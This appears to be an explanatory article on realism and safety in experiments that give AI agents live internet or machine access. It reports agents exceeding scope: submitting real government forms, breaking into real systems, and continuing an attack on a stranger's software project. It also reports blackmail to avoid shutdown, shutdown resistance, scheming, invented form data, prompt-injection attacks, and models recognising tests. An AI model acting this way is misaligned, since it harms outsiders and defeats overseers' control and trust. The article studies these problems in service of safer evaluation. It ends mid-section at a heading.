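# Realism and safety in experiments that give AI agents access to the internet or to physical machines

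## What realism and safety mean in an agent experiment

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or the controller of a machine. Companies, universities and government institutes run experiments on agents to learn what they can do and how they behave, often before the public gets access to them. The setting for an experiment can be a closed imitation in which nothing the agent does reaches anyone, or it can include the real internet, real people or real equipment. Realism here means how closely that setting resembles the one where people will later use the agent. Safety here means protecting people and systems outside the experiment from what the agent does during the test. The word more often refers to the safety of the finished product, but an experiment that aims to make a product safer can itself be unsafe.

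### One task: filling in a web form

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can renew a resident's parking permit on a city's website. The agent's model only takes in text and images and outputs text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model its instruction and a picture or text version of the page. The model responds with an action, such as typing a plate number into the third box. The harness carries out the action in a browser and returns the changed page. This repeats until the agent submits the form, gives up or reaches a limit on time or steps. A run is one such attempt, from the first instruction until the agent stops.

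The same model can produce different results with different harnesses, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and harness together. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, add that the environment, grading method and computing budget also affect the score. They compare a controlled test to a wind tunnel, which shows how an airfoil behaves in the chosen airflow but does not guarantee how it will behave in any other. Chance also affects results, so evaluators repeat runs. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The evaluator also has to check the database for the renewed permit, because the agent's report that it renewed the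 permit does not count as success.

In a cautious design, the browser, a copy of the city's site and a database of invented residents all sit inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems. A sandbox can separate the agent from the evaluator's own computers and still leave a path to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately left such a path open in the cybersecurity tests described in its *Incident Report*.

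An agent has live access when its actions can reach real systems, people or machines. The scope of an experiment is the set of targets and actions that it permits. An agent with live access to the permit site might have a scope that allows it to read every page and fill in every box, but not to press Submit. Pressing it would then be an out-of-scope action. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, submitted several times by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page.

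### A setting can look real and still predict badly

Fidelity is how closely a test setting matches the real one in a stated respect, such as tools, people or consequences. A copy of the permit site, for example, may reproduce every box on the page but have no clerk to process applications. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of how agents cope with unfamiliar conditions on the command line, used an AI judge to rate each test condition from 1 to 5 on whether it could arise in practice, and separately on how faithfully the software reproduced it. Across three sets of tasks, the averages were between 3.74 and 3.81 for plausibility and between 4.35 and 4.51 for faithfulness. If the judge is right, the conditions were faithfully reproduced but somewhat less plausible.

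Neither rating measures external validity, the extent to which a test result holds in the setting that the evaluator wants to predict. External validity is a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, whereas fidelity is a property of the test setting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as information about one specific configuration. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists resemblance to real use as one of several criteria. The others include a representative sample of models, results that survive changes in the set-up, and a check on whether the agent's awareness of being tested could have affected the results. Evaluators can also try to quantify external validity. *SimVerity* (2026), which deals with agents that control physical systems, examines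 how often a pass in the simulator is followed by a failure in deployment.

The gap between realism and safety is easiest to see when a sandbox fails without a visible error. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes an imitation database, built for business agents to search, that returned plausible but wrong answers in pilot runs. When a field name was misspelled, for instance, the database ignored the filter and returned everything instead of an error, and the agent carried on as if the results had been filtered. Another fault kept certain records out of reach whatever the agent tried, so the agent could not commit the violation that the researchers wanted to measure. They found this fault through an audit of ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. They discarded 51 pilot runs in all.

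People are harder to imitate than databases. Many tests use a second AI model to play the customer or the clerk, so the phrase "simulated agent" now has two meanings. It can mean an agent under test that acts in a simulated world, like the permit agent in its sandbox, or an agent that plays a person in that world. The second kind is judged by how well it stands in for a human being. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared model-played customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of retail support tasks. The success rate of the agent under test varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were politer than people and asked more questions. They made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult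 ones, so the evaluator could not correct the error by adding or subtracting a constant.

Other agents of the second kind replace volunteers in studies of human behaviour. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) used them to predict how taxing people would find a task. Some predictions were the reverse of the human results, and they remained so when the researchers repeated one experiment with models from two other companies. Agreement between simulators is therefore weak evidence that any of them resembles a person.

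Omissions from a test setting can mislead as much as errors in it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a test with only a few tools may hide an agent's inability to choose among many. For example, a test that gives a permit agent only a browser can't show whether the agent would mistakenly email the mayor if it also had an email tool.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

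How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A capability test measures what an agent can do when it tries, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. On the permit site, a capability test checks whether the agent can get the permit renewed. A propensity test might check whether the agent stops to ask or makes up a number when the form requires a document number that nobody gave it.

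*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a model choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. None of these is a wrong answer, so the choice is evidence of the model's attitude to risk. The paper also found that such propensities produced predictable differences in task performance between systems of similar ability, so a capability score can partly reflect propensity.

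A capability test needs real obstacles. The copy of the permit site should have the same awkward date field and ten-minute session timeout as the original, and the agent should have the tools and time it would have in use. A failed run by itself is weak evidence that the agent lacks an ability, because an agent can have an ability without displaying it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls having the ability competence and successfully displaying it performance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons a test can miss an ability, such as a step limit that cuts runs short or a pop-up that stops every agent at the same point. It also cites cybersecurity tests in which scores were still rising at a budget of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A capability test can still work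 if the agent knows it is being tested, as long as the agent tries to succeed.

An agent's knowledge that it is being tested can spoil the result of a propensity test. An agent that recognises a mock website misleads nobody when it invents a document number, so the evaluator learns little about what it would do to a real clerk. The situation has to convince the agent, and a verbal description is a poor substitute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast a questionnaire, which tells a model that it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself, with what an agent at work would receive. The agent would see one email about a new model among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy, with no menu of answers. They concede that their case against questionnaires is preliminary. Sceptics and test builders both find it plausible that acting in a situation is closer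 evidence of an agent's behaviour than commenting on one.

I am assuming that agreement without a survey to support it. The argument is based instead on the differences the two authors list in inputs, available actions, interaction with the environment and internal processing.

Evaluators can also build a situation and let the agent act in it. Anthropic created a fictional company in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown, with no real people involved. But in a later discussion of simulated tests, Anthropic cautioned that a model that doesn't mention being in a test may still recognize it in subtler ways.

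### Why evaluators switch off safeguards

Released AI products have safeguards around the model, including input and output filters, instructions, and reviews. These safeguards interfere with capability tests. If a filter rejects the request, the model never attempts the task, yet Zhu and colleagues note that a scoring program may record a failure. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, each relaxed some filters for the other. Anthropic explained that the filters would have interfered with completing the tests.

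Anthropic later ran its product filters on the records of three cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Every filter triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Had the filters been on during the tests, they would have prevented the break-ins, but the evaluators would have learned almost nothing about the models' skill.

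The same model can therefore be more dangerous under test than in ordinary use. It may also be new, with abilities that nobody yet knows. Cybersecurity tests add to the risk because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles and because evaluators run them many thousands of times, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The models in the three break-ins still had their safety training, which is part of the model itself, but it did not prevent the break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that testing without safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

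### The trade-off, and where it breaks down

An evaluator who uses a copy of the permit site learns how the agent handles the copy. The copy lacks whatever its builders did not know about or could not imitate, such as last week's redesign or a clerk's odd reply. The live site includes those things, so the agent's behaviour there is direct evidence of how it handles the real site. But when the agent invents a document number on the live site, the evaluator learns something about the agent and the false number also enters a clerk's queue. The clerk never agreed to take part in the experiment and may never find out about it.

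Repetition makes this worse. A law professor calculates that a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 tasks occurs about 100 times in a million. The calculation appears in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, an article about a browser test that sent police an invented witness statement.

Still, some kinds of realism add more risk than others, and some add none. Clutter, accurate error messages and tasks of realistic length can all be included in a sandbox. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* describes repairing its database and confirming the repairs with a script of fifteen checks, which made the results more trustworthy and put nobody at risk. A propensity test requires the agent to have good reason to treat the clerk as real, but no real person has to suffer the consequences of the agent's actions.

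Some unrealistic tests, however, are dangerous. If a prompt describes a fictional company and says there is no internet connection when one is open, it can lead the agent to treat real systems as part of the fiction. Anthropic first explained its three break-ins largely in this way. It later put more of the blame on the models, which were inclined to think the internet was simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real, perhaps because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

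Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an unreleased model whose task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form, several times in the same evaluation. A more reliable copy, with no route to the real site, would have made the test more realistic and safer.

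## The levels of access, from closed simulation to open deployment

Evaluators can choose from more settings than a copy of a website and the live site. Some tests have no working website and instead use records of earlier runs or a language model that imitates a website. Others let the agent read the real web but not write to it, or let it write only after a person has approved the message. Eight levels of access cover most current practice.

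| Level | What is real | Who is at risk | Exact repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded logs | Past events | People whose data is in the logs | Yes, until the new run departs from the record |
| Tools imitated by a language model | The agent's choices | Nobody outside the test | Only if the imitator's responses are saved |
| Real tools in a container, with copies of websites | Tools, forms and databases | Nobody, while the isolation holds | Yes, after a reset |
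| Stored or filtered web | Finding and choosing a site | Nobody if the web is stored; depends on the filter otherwise | Yes if stored, no if filtered |
| Live reading | Today's pages | Site operators, slightly | No |
| Live writing with limits or approval | Pages, forms and recipients | Recipients and site operators | No |
| Supervised pilot | Users, their accounts and their requests | Users and the people they deal with | No |
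| Open deployment | Everything, including attackers | Anyone the agents can reach | No |

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so no level guarantees that an agent will do the same thing twice. At some levels, though, an evaluator can guarantee that every run starts from the same state and that the same action gets the same response. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) distinguishes this kind of repeatability from external validity, which a repeatable test can lack.

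An example helps to compare the levels. A teacher wants to know whether a small museum can host thirty children on a Monday, and the agent's task is to ask the museum through the contact form on its website.

### Levels with no route to the museum

With recorded logs, the museum's form exists only in the record of an earlier agent filling it in. An evaluator can have a model judge that record, for instance on whether the agent should have given out the teacher's private phone number. A developer can also replay it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, feeds the stored model and tool responses back to the program that used them. By default, it stops the replay as soon as anything diverges from the recording. A more permissive setting continues with a warning and can then send some model calls to the real provider, so even a replay may have a live connection.

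A replay is good for checking whether a change to the harness has broken something. It can't show how the museum would have answered a differently worded enquiry, because nobody sent one. The main risk is to privacy, since logs of real use contain names and messages. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training agents, calls for removing user data before a record enters the training set.

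A second language model can supply the missing responses by imitating the tools. When the agent presses Send, this model writes something like "Thank you, we will reply within two days", and it may well do so even if the agent left a required box empty. ToolEmu, an early test of this type, used GPT-4 to imitate 311 tools. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, put the time it takes at about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found as real-world risks. For the museum task, this level can quickly show whether the agent writes a sensible enquiry and keeps private details out of it, but it cannot reliably show whether the enquiry would arrive.

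A working form can run in a container, a package of software isolated from the rest of the computer. *WebHarbor* (2026) makes copies of real websites in which submitting a form changes the site's database, the change persists after the page reloads, and a reset restores the copy byte for byte. The agent now has to satisfy the form's rules, and the evaluator can check the database for the enquiry. *HarnessRisk* (2026) adds local stand-ins for email, messaging and payment, with invented credentials. If the agent also emails the museum, the message goes to a simulated mailbox that the evaluator can read.

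Researchers use local tools as much for measurement as for safety. *DynSTEER* (2026), a method for judging agents while they work, ran 509 scenarios on local tools because live services go down, change their data formats, respond slowly and limit the number of requests. Local tools also let the researchers inspect the state of the system after each stage. But containers can fail to load. *DynSTEER* sampled 100 tasks from a separate set of programming tasks and had to discard all but 39 for this reason.

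A copy of a single site leaves out the step of finding the right site. An agent told by a teacher to "ask the museum", for example, has to find the right museum and then its contact page. A stored web keeps that step by giving the agent many sites to move between. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the closest current example, the test environment for auto browse, which is a Chrome feature that lets an agent act on websites. When the agent goes to an ordinary address, such as YouTube's, a proxy (a program that intercepts network requests) serves a synthetic site from the same machine, so no request reaches the public internet. Google has thousands of these synthetic sites.

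The pages are synthetic, so the agent finds an invented website at the museum's address. An archive of saved pages would show the real website as it was on a certain day, including its out-of-date opening hours, but no one would receive a message sent through a saved form. A filter lets the agent reach some live addresses and blocks others. Live pages keep changing, so the evaluator can't repeat a run exactly, and the risk depends on what the filter lets through.

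### Reading live pages

With live reading, the agent's requests go to the museum's own server. The agent may discover that the museum moved its form to a ticketing company last week. The test ends once the agent has drafted the enquiry. The evaluator learns whether the agent can find the form today and what it would have written, but not whether the museum would have understood it.

Search and navigation tasks on live sites, like those in *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), come close to this level. The paper warns that changing content and open-ended tasks can make results noisy and inconsistent. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents on live websites, lists what goes wrong: new layouts, pop-ups, redirects, network errors and defences against automated visitors. Its software tries to load the first page several times before giving up. It also records whether the agent, the website or the sandbox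 caused a run to end, because a score that mixed these causes would be hard to interpret.

A few page views do almost no harm. The harm grows with the number of runs, because each run uses some of a small site's capacity. A few links also change something as soon as anyone opens them, such as a link that confirms a subscription. Live pages can contain text written to mislead an agent, but an agent with no login and no way to send anything has little that an attacker could use.

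### Writing to live sites

When the agent submits the live form, its message goes to a volunteer at the museum. The evaluator can find out whether the message gets through the spam filter, whether a person understands it, and how the agent responds if the volunteer says the museum is closed on Mondays but offers Tuesday. If the school group is invented, the volunteer may hold a date for a visit that won't happen. The volunteer also remembers the first run, so a second run doesn't repeat the same conditions.

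Evaluators who let an agent send messages usually add limits, such as capping the number of messages or having a person approve each draft before it goes out. Approval protects recipients from the worst drafts, but it also changes what the test measures, because the evaluator never sees what a rejected message would have led to.

Two public experiments have run at this level long enough to show what it involves. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They gave it a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and checked on it daily. Apple's rules required a human to make the final public release. The researchers stopped two rehearsals before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. In the main run, the agent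 built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple gave its decision ten days later. The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find credentials it already had.

Apple's form asked for a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction, although it had asked for help with the credentials earlier. Apple approved the app, and the researchers discovered the invented number only when they went through the logs, so a test that recorded only the outcome would have missed it. They had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. If an agent did the same on the museum's form, the volunteer would have nobody to ring back.

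Kapoor and colleagues concede that such runs are hard to reproduce because the web keeps growing. Next year's agent will have information that this one lacked, possibly including the published account of the test. The team released its logs, so outsiders can check the analysis but can't rerun the experiment. The team's term "open-world evaluation" covers more than tests with live access. They classify tests by whether the setting is live, how long and complex the task is, how few tasks there are, whether people may help, and whether the researchers read the logs closely, and no single criterion is decisive. An agent playing Pokémon in a sandbox counts as an open-world evaluation even though it can't reach anyone outside the sandbox.

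The second experiment, AI Village, has run every weekday since 1 April 2025. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a group that grew from four agents to more than 15, each with its own computer, Google account and GitHub account. The agents work four hours a day and share a group chat. The charity that runs the experiment usually sets a new goal each week, such as holding an event or selling merchandise, and then sends only a handful of messages. Computing and infrastructure cost about $10,000 a month.

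Contact with outsiders has been the hardest part to manage. Until August 2025, any viewer could write in the chat. Viewers helped the early agents when they got stuck, but also sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. The organisers closed the chat once the agents could work without help, partly to be surer that the agents were coming up with their own strategies.

The opposite problem then appeared when agents in the Village tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, as Kapoor and colleagues mention. The software developer Simon Willison published a screenshot of one, in which GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a group that teaches research computing, for its training materials and added that no reply was needed. Such an email takes perhaps a minute to read. The agents had no good way to judge whether the reader wanted to give it that time, and Binksmith reports that they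 often overestimated the value of their messages or ignored the question.

Agents in the Village must now submit the recipient and text of a new message before sending it, and the organisers approve it only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. The organisers tell the agents to ask and, after a refusal, prompt them not to go ahead, so the rule depends at least partly on the agents' cooperation.

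### From a limited preview to general release

Evaluators write the tasks in all of these tests, but in a pilot the users write them. The teacher installs the agent in her own browser, where she is already logged in to her school email, and types "sort out the museum thing". The developer learns what users ask for and which sites they use. The teacher has agreed to try an unfinished product, but the museum still hasn't agreed to take part.

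In August 2025 Anthropic released a browser agent called Claude for Chrome to 1,000 paying subscribers. The main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document for an agent to follow. In one test, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

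About one attack in nine therefore still succeeded when the pilot began. Limits on use partly compensated for this. Users chose which sites the agent could access, the agent asked before publishing anything, making a purchase or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. It also advised users to keep to sites they trusted. Anthropic ran its attack tests in a mode with fewer confirmations, so ordinary users may have been somewhat better protected than the figures suggest.

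Anthropic next released a beta version to everyone on the same subscription plan. For this release it used a stronger test, an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7% of the time under the pilot's safeguards and 2.0% under improved ones. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the rate fell to 1.4%. Anthropic described even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

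General release followed in 2026, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* attributes to improved defences. An Anthropic safety guide reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the next model across 129 scenarios.

These numbers come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend from 23.6% down to zero. The progress is still real, because the Sonnet 4 comparison kept the model and the attacker the same and changed only the safeguards. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, with one result each, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and attackers don't choose at random. The figures also don't measure how often the agent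 makes its own mistakes, such as giving a museum the wrong date.

In open deployment, mistakes of that sort become visible because there are so many users. A museum that received one odd enquiry during a pilot may receive fifty in a term, from teachers who don't know each other. The developer can see rare failures and new attacks that 1,000 testers would probably have missed, but only after they have affected people. Singh and colleagues note that continuous monitoring at this stage helps only if someone fixes problems promptly, and that it exposes data for as long as it runs.

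### Two published scales

Li and colleagues sort tests of agent safety into five levels by how realistic the environment is. Static tests use recorded interactions. Emulated tests use a language model to simulate the tools. Sandboxed tests give the agent real or simplified tools in an isolated environment, containerised tests run real tools in a container, and live tests use real websites and services. Of the 40 tests they compared, 34 are sandboxed, four are containerised, one is emulated and one is live. The few static tests they discuss are not among the 40. They concede that some tests are close to the boundary between two levels.

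Verma's scale sets what an agent may access at each stage of development. While the agent learns from recorded examples, or from pairs of better and worse actions, it sees only logs. When it learns by trial and error, it works in a sandbox or against an imitation of the site's internal systems. Before release, it goes through a dry run, in which the software performs the steps without putting them into effect. The agent reaches the live system only in production, where its irreversible actions are limited in scope and rate, and a person must confirm the risky ones.

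The two scales overlap at the closed end, where Li and colleagues make finer distinctions, and differ most over live systems. Li and colleagues treat live testing as one more kind of test. Verma's scale has no live test, and Verma says that agents able to take real actions should never train or undergo reinforcement learning tests on the live system. The app experiment and AI Village would both break that rule if it applied to every kind of test. But Verma's argument is about repetition, because an agent that learns by trial and error explores actions nobody foresaw and may take an irreversible one ten thousand times overnight. That is a very good reason to keep training away from the museum's form, but a weaker reason to forbid a single enquiry that a person has read first.

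Neither scale has a step for live reading or for a limited pilot. Li and colleagues put an agent that reads a page in the same category as one that submits a form, although only the second can fill a volunteer's inbox. Verma's table does record whether an action is irreversible and whether a person must confirm it, both of which someone deciding on access needs to know.

Evaluators still need the lower levels of access after they move to a higher one. Singh and colleagues describe a similar sequence for systems that control machines, and point out that evaluators cannot use a field trial to recover a software fault that nobody logged. If the museum's form rejects an enquiry on the live site, the evaluator may have to go back to the container to find out why.

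### What "internet access" leaves open

A level is a useful summary of several settings that an evaluator chooses separately. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists budgets, tool permissions, credentials and channels for human approval as distinct parts of an agent system. *HarnessRisk* specifies the permitted tools and the network rules for each test case. Li and colleagues classify the agent's tools separately from the realism of the environment. In 26 of their 40 tests the agent has only a fixed set of tools, and in seven it has an open set that may include running code.

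The network setting determines which addresses the agent can reach, and its credentials determine what it can do there and in whose name. An enquiry can embarrass whoever's account it comes from, whether that is the evaluator's test account or the teacher's own. An experiment may spend money on computing, or it may let the agent buy things. The app experiment cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent on checking Apple's review queue, and this harmed nobody outside the project. Giving the agent a payment card to use on the museum's ticket page could harm other people.

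The three experiments described above all had internet access:

| Setting | App Store experiment | AI Village | Claude for Chrome pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Accounts supplied for the test | A Google and a GitHub account for each agent | The user's own logins |
| Contact with people | Apple's reviewers | Outsiders, after approval by the organisers | Anyone the user can reach, with confirmation of risky actions |
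| Scale | One main agent, ten days | More than 15 agents, more than a year | 1,000 users |

The risk of an experiment depends partly on how many agents it runs. With a limit of five messages per agent, fifteen agents can still send seventy-five to one museum, and if they share a chat, they can all take up the same bad idea. The risk also depends on safeguards, since Anthropic's three break-ins required both an open network and disabled filters.

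Suppose two research groups report that they tested the museum task "with internet access". The first ran one agent with no accounts, let it read pages, and blocked every submission. The second ran 200 agents at once with the filters off, gave each a working email account and a payment card, and checked the logs the following week. If the agents misread the task, the first group has a bad draft in a log file, but the second group's agents may have sent the museum 200 enquiries and made several paid bookings before anyone checks the logs.

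## How realism changes what a test measures

The choice of access level affects an experiment's results as well as its risks. An agent may handle a copy of the museum's form differently from the live one because the copy lacks something or because the agent has noticed that the form is a copy. An evaluator who knows in which direction these differences bias a result can sometimes allow for them.

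### Do more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour?

Li and colleagues sorted 40 tests of agent safety by realism and concluded that the more realistic tests consistently report higher rates of unsafe behaviour. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety with ToolEmu. OpenAgentSafety gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging tools in containers. Agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of the tasks that it classes as safety-vulnerable, even though the prompts were harmless. ToolEmu, which imitates the tools, recorded failures 23.9% of the time.

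The two figures measure different things. ToolEmu's 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent it tested, while OpenAgentSafety's range covers only tasks it classes as vulnerable. ToolEmu uses a model to judge 144 cases, while OpenAgentSafety uses a model and fixed rules to judge 356 multi-turn tasks. The tests are also two years apart, so they examined different generations of agents. The gap would be wider if ToolEmu's figure counted only the failures that human reviewers confirmed.

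High rates also turn up in less realistic settings. In SafeAgentBench, a household simulator, the highest risk rate on detailed hazardous tasks was 69%. In a sandboxed test, Grok 4 resisted being shut down in 97% of trials. ODCV-Bench, which runs in containers and tests whether agents break rules to meet a target, found rates between 12% and 67% across twelve models. These tests cover different risks, so they can't refute the claim, but they suggest that the choice of risk matters at least as much as the level of realism. Only five of the 40 tests use containers or live systems, so there is little evidence for the word "consistently".

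Li and colleagues also ran the same twelve models on two tests of prompt injection, which is a much better comparison. Attacks succeeded more often against every model on AgentDojo, the more realistic test. Success rates there ranged from 40% to 100%, whereas on InjecAgent the rate was 0% for ten models and 2% and 42% for the other two. Both tests score by fixed rules, but they use different tasks and attacks. The AgentDojo figures are also surprising, because every attack reportedly succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues explain that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.4% success rate that Anthropic measured for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with its browser safeguards on, so the comparison needs replication.

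Realism can also lower the rate at which attacks fully succeed. In WASP, the one live test among the 40, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". A more capable agent might complete the harmful task in the same setting.

Changing one feature of an experiment and keeping the rest the same shows that feature's effect more clearly. In one test of scheming, in which an agent secretly works against its operators, removing a single tool lowered the scheming rate from 59% to 3%. Both versions were sandboxed, so calling a test "sandboxed" can leave out details that greatly affect the result.

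Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, varied how realistic a test was. They used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays all the people and software in it while the model being tested responds. The auditor worked from the same 149 scenario instructions in each condition, but in the more realistic one it revised each of its moves until the result looked more like ordinary use. In that condition, concerning behaviour, as scored by judge models, rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5.

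This happened because the revisions changed the situations the models faced. GPT-5.5 had scored badly largely because it took drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator when it found evidence of wrongdoing and no human was available. The realistic versions usually included someone to talk to, and GPT-5.5 raised the matter with that person instead. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blunt harmful requests in the original versions, but it went along when the same harm was part of routine work. Realism therefore changes which kinds of unsafe behaviour a test can find, and it can raise or lower the rate of unsafe behaviour.

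### How a model recognises a test

Some clues that an agent is being tested are technical. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was. The agent found the institute's name in network settings and certificates, worked out an employee's full name from a username, and concluded that it was in a test. Removing such details helps only up to a point, because an unusually empty computer also suggests a test.

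Details in the story can also give agents clues that they are in a test. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated space habitat. In early versions, crew members had placeholder names, and two instrument readings in the same watch could carry the same timestamp. The agents noticed these faults. After the researchers fixed them, words such as "simulation" appeared in the agents' reports in only three of 672 episodes. The researchers interpret this result cautiously because an agent can leave a suspicion out of its report.

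Researchers have two main ways to measure how often a model recognizes a test. They can count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning, which gives a lower limit. They can also show the model a record of a test and a record of real use and ask which is more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the test about half the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this second measure as closer to an upper limit.

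| Model | Chose the original test as more realistic | Chose the revised test as more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 almost never mentioned a test in its reasoning, yet it identified the original test about 99% of the time when asked to compare it with a real situation. An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have thought the test far more convincing than it was. The comparison is also imperfect, because an agent at work sees one situation without a real one beside it. A dramatic plot or an unusually long record may reveal the test in a side-by-side comparison without affecting what the model does during the run.

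### What models do when they suspect a test

A model that suspects someone is judging its conduct has a reason to behave well, so a test may understate the harm it would otherwise do. If the model instead suspects that the people and systems around it are fake, it may lose a reason to be careful, and the test may overstate the harm.

*SayDo* (2026) offers some evidence of the first effect. It tests models that control simulated robots, either by asking for a single response or by letting the model act, see the result and act again. On hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of the longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of those where it did not.

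The researchers didn't control which episodes made a model suspect a test. An obviously dangerous instruction may make a model both suspect a test and refuse, so the suspicion may not have caused the refusal. Suspicion also doesn't always make a model more cautious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, but it guessed that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

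In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) changed what the model knew. They started from the record of an incident at AISI in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project during a cybersecurity test. When a run gets too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces earlier steps with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying all the responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

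With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young base their case against questionnaires on this kind of gap between what a model answers and what it does.

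The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The models also started from a history in which the attack was already under way, which may have made them more likely to continue it than they would have been to start one.

Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in this comparison, produced no attacks. But its reasoning more often mentioned that the test might be about alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, and the researchers think this may explain part of the improvement. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of simulated tests, the model sometimes attacked a target it had already described as likely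 to be real. These attacks violated the scope of the exercise whether or not the target was real.

### Anthropic's simulated replication

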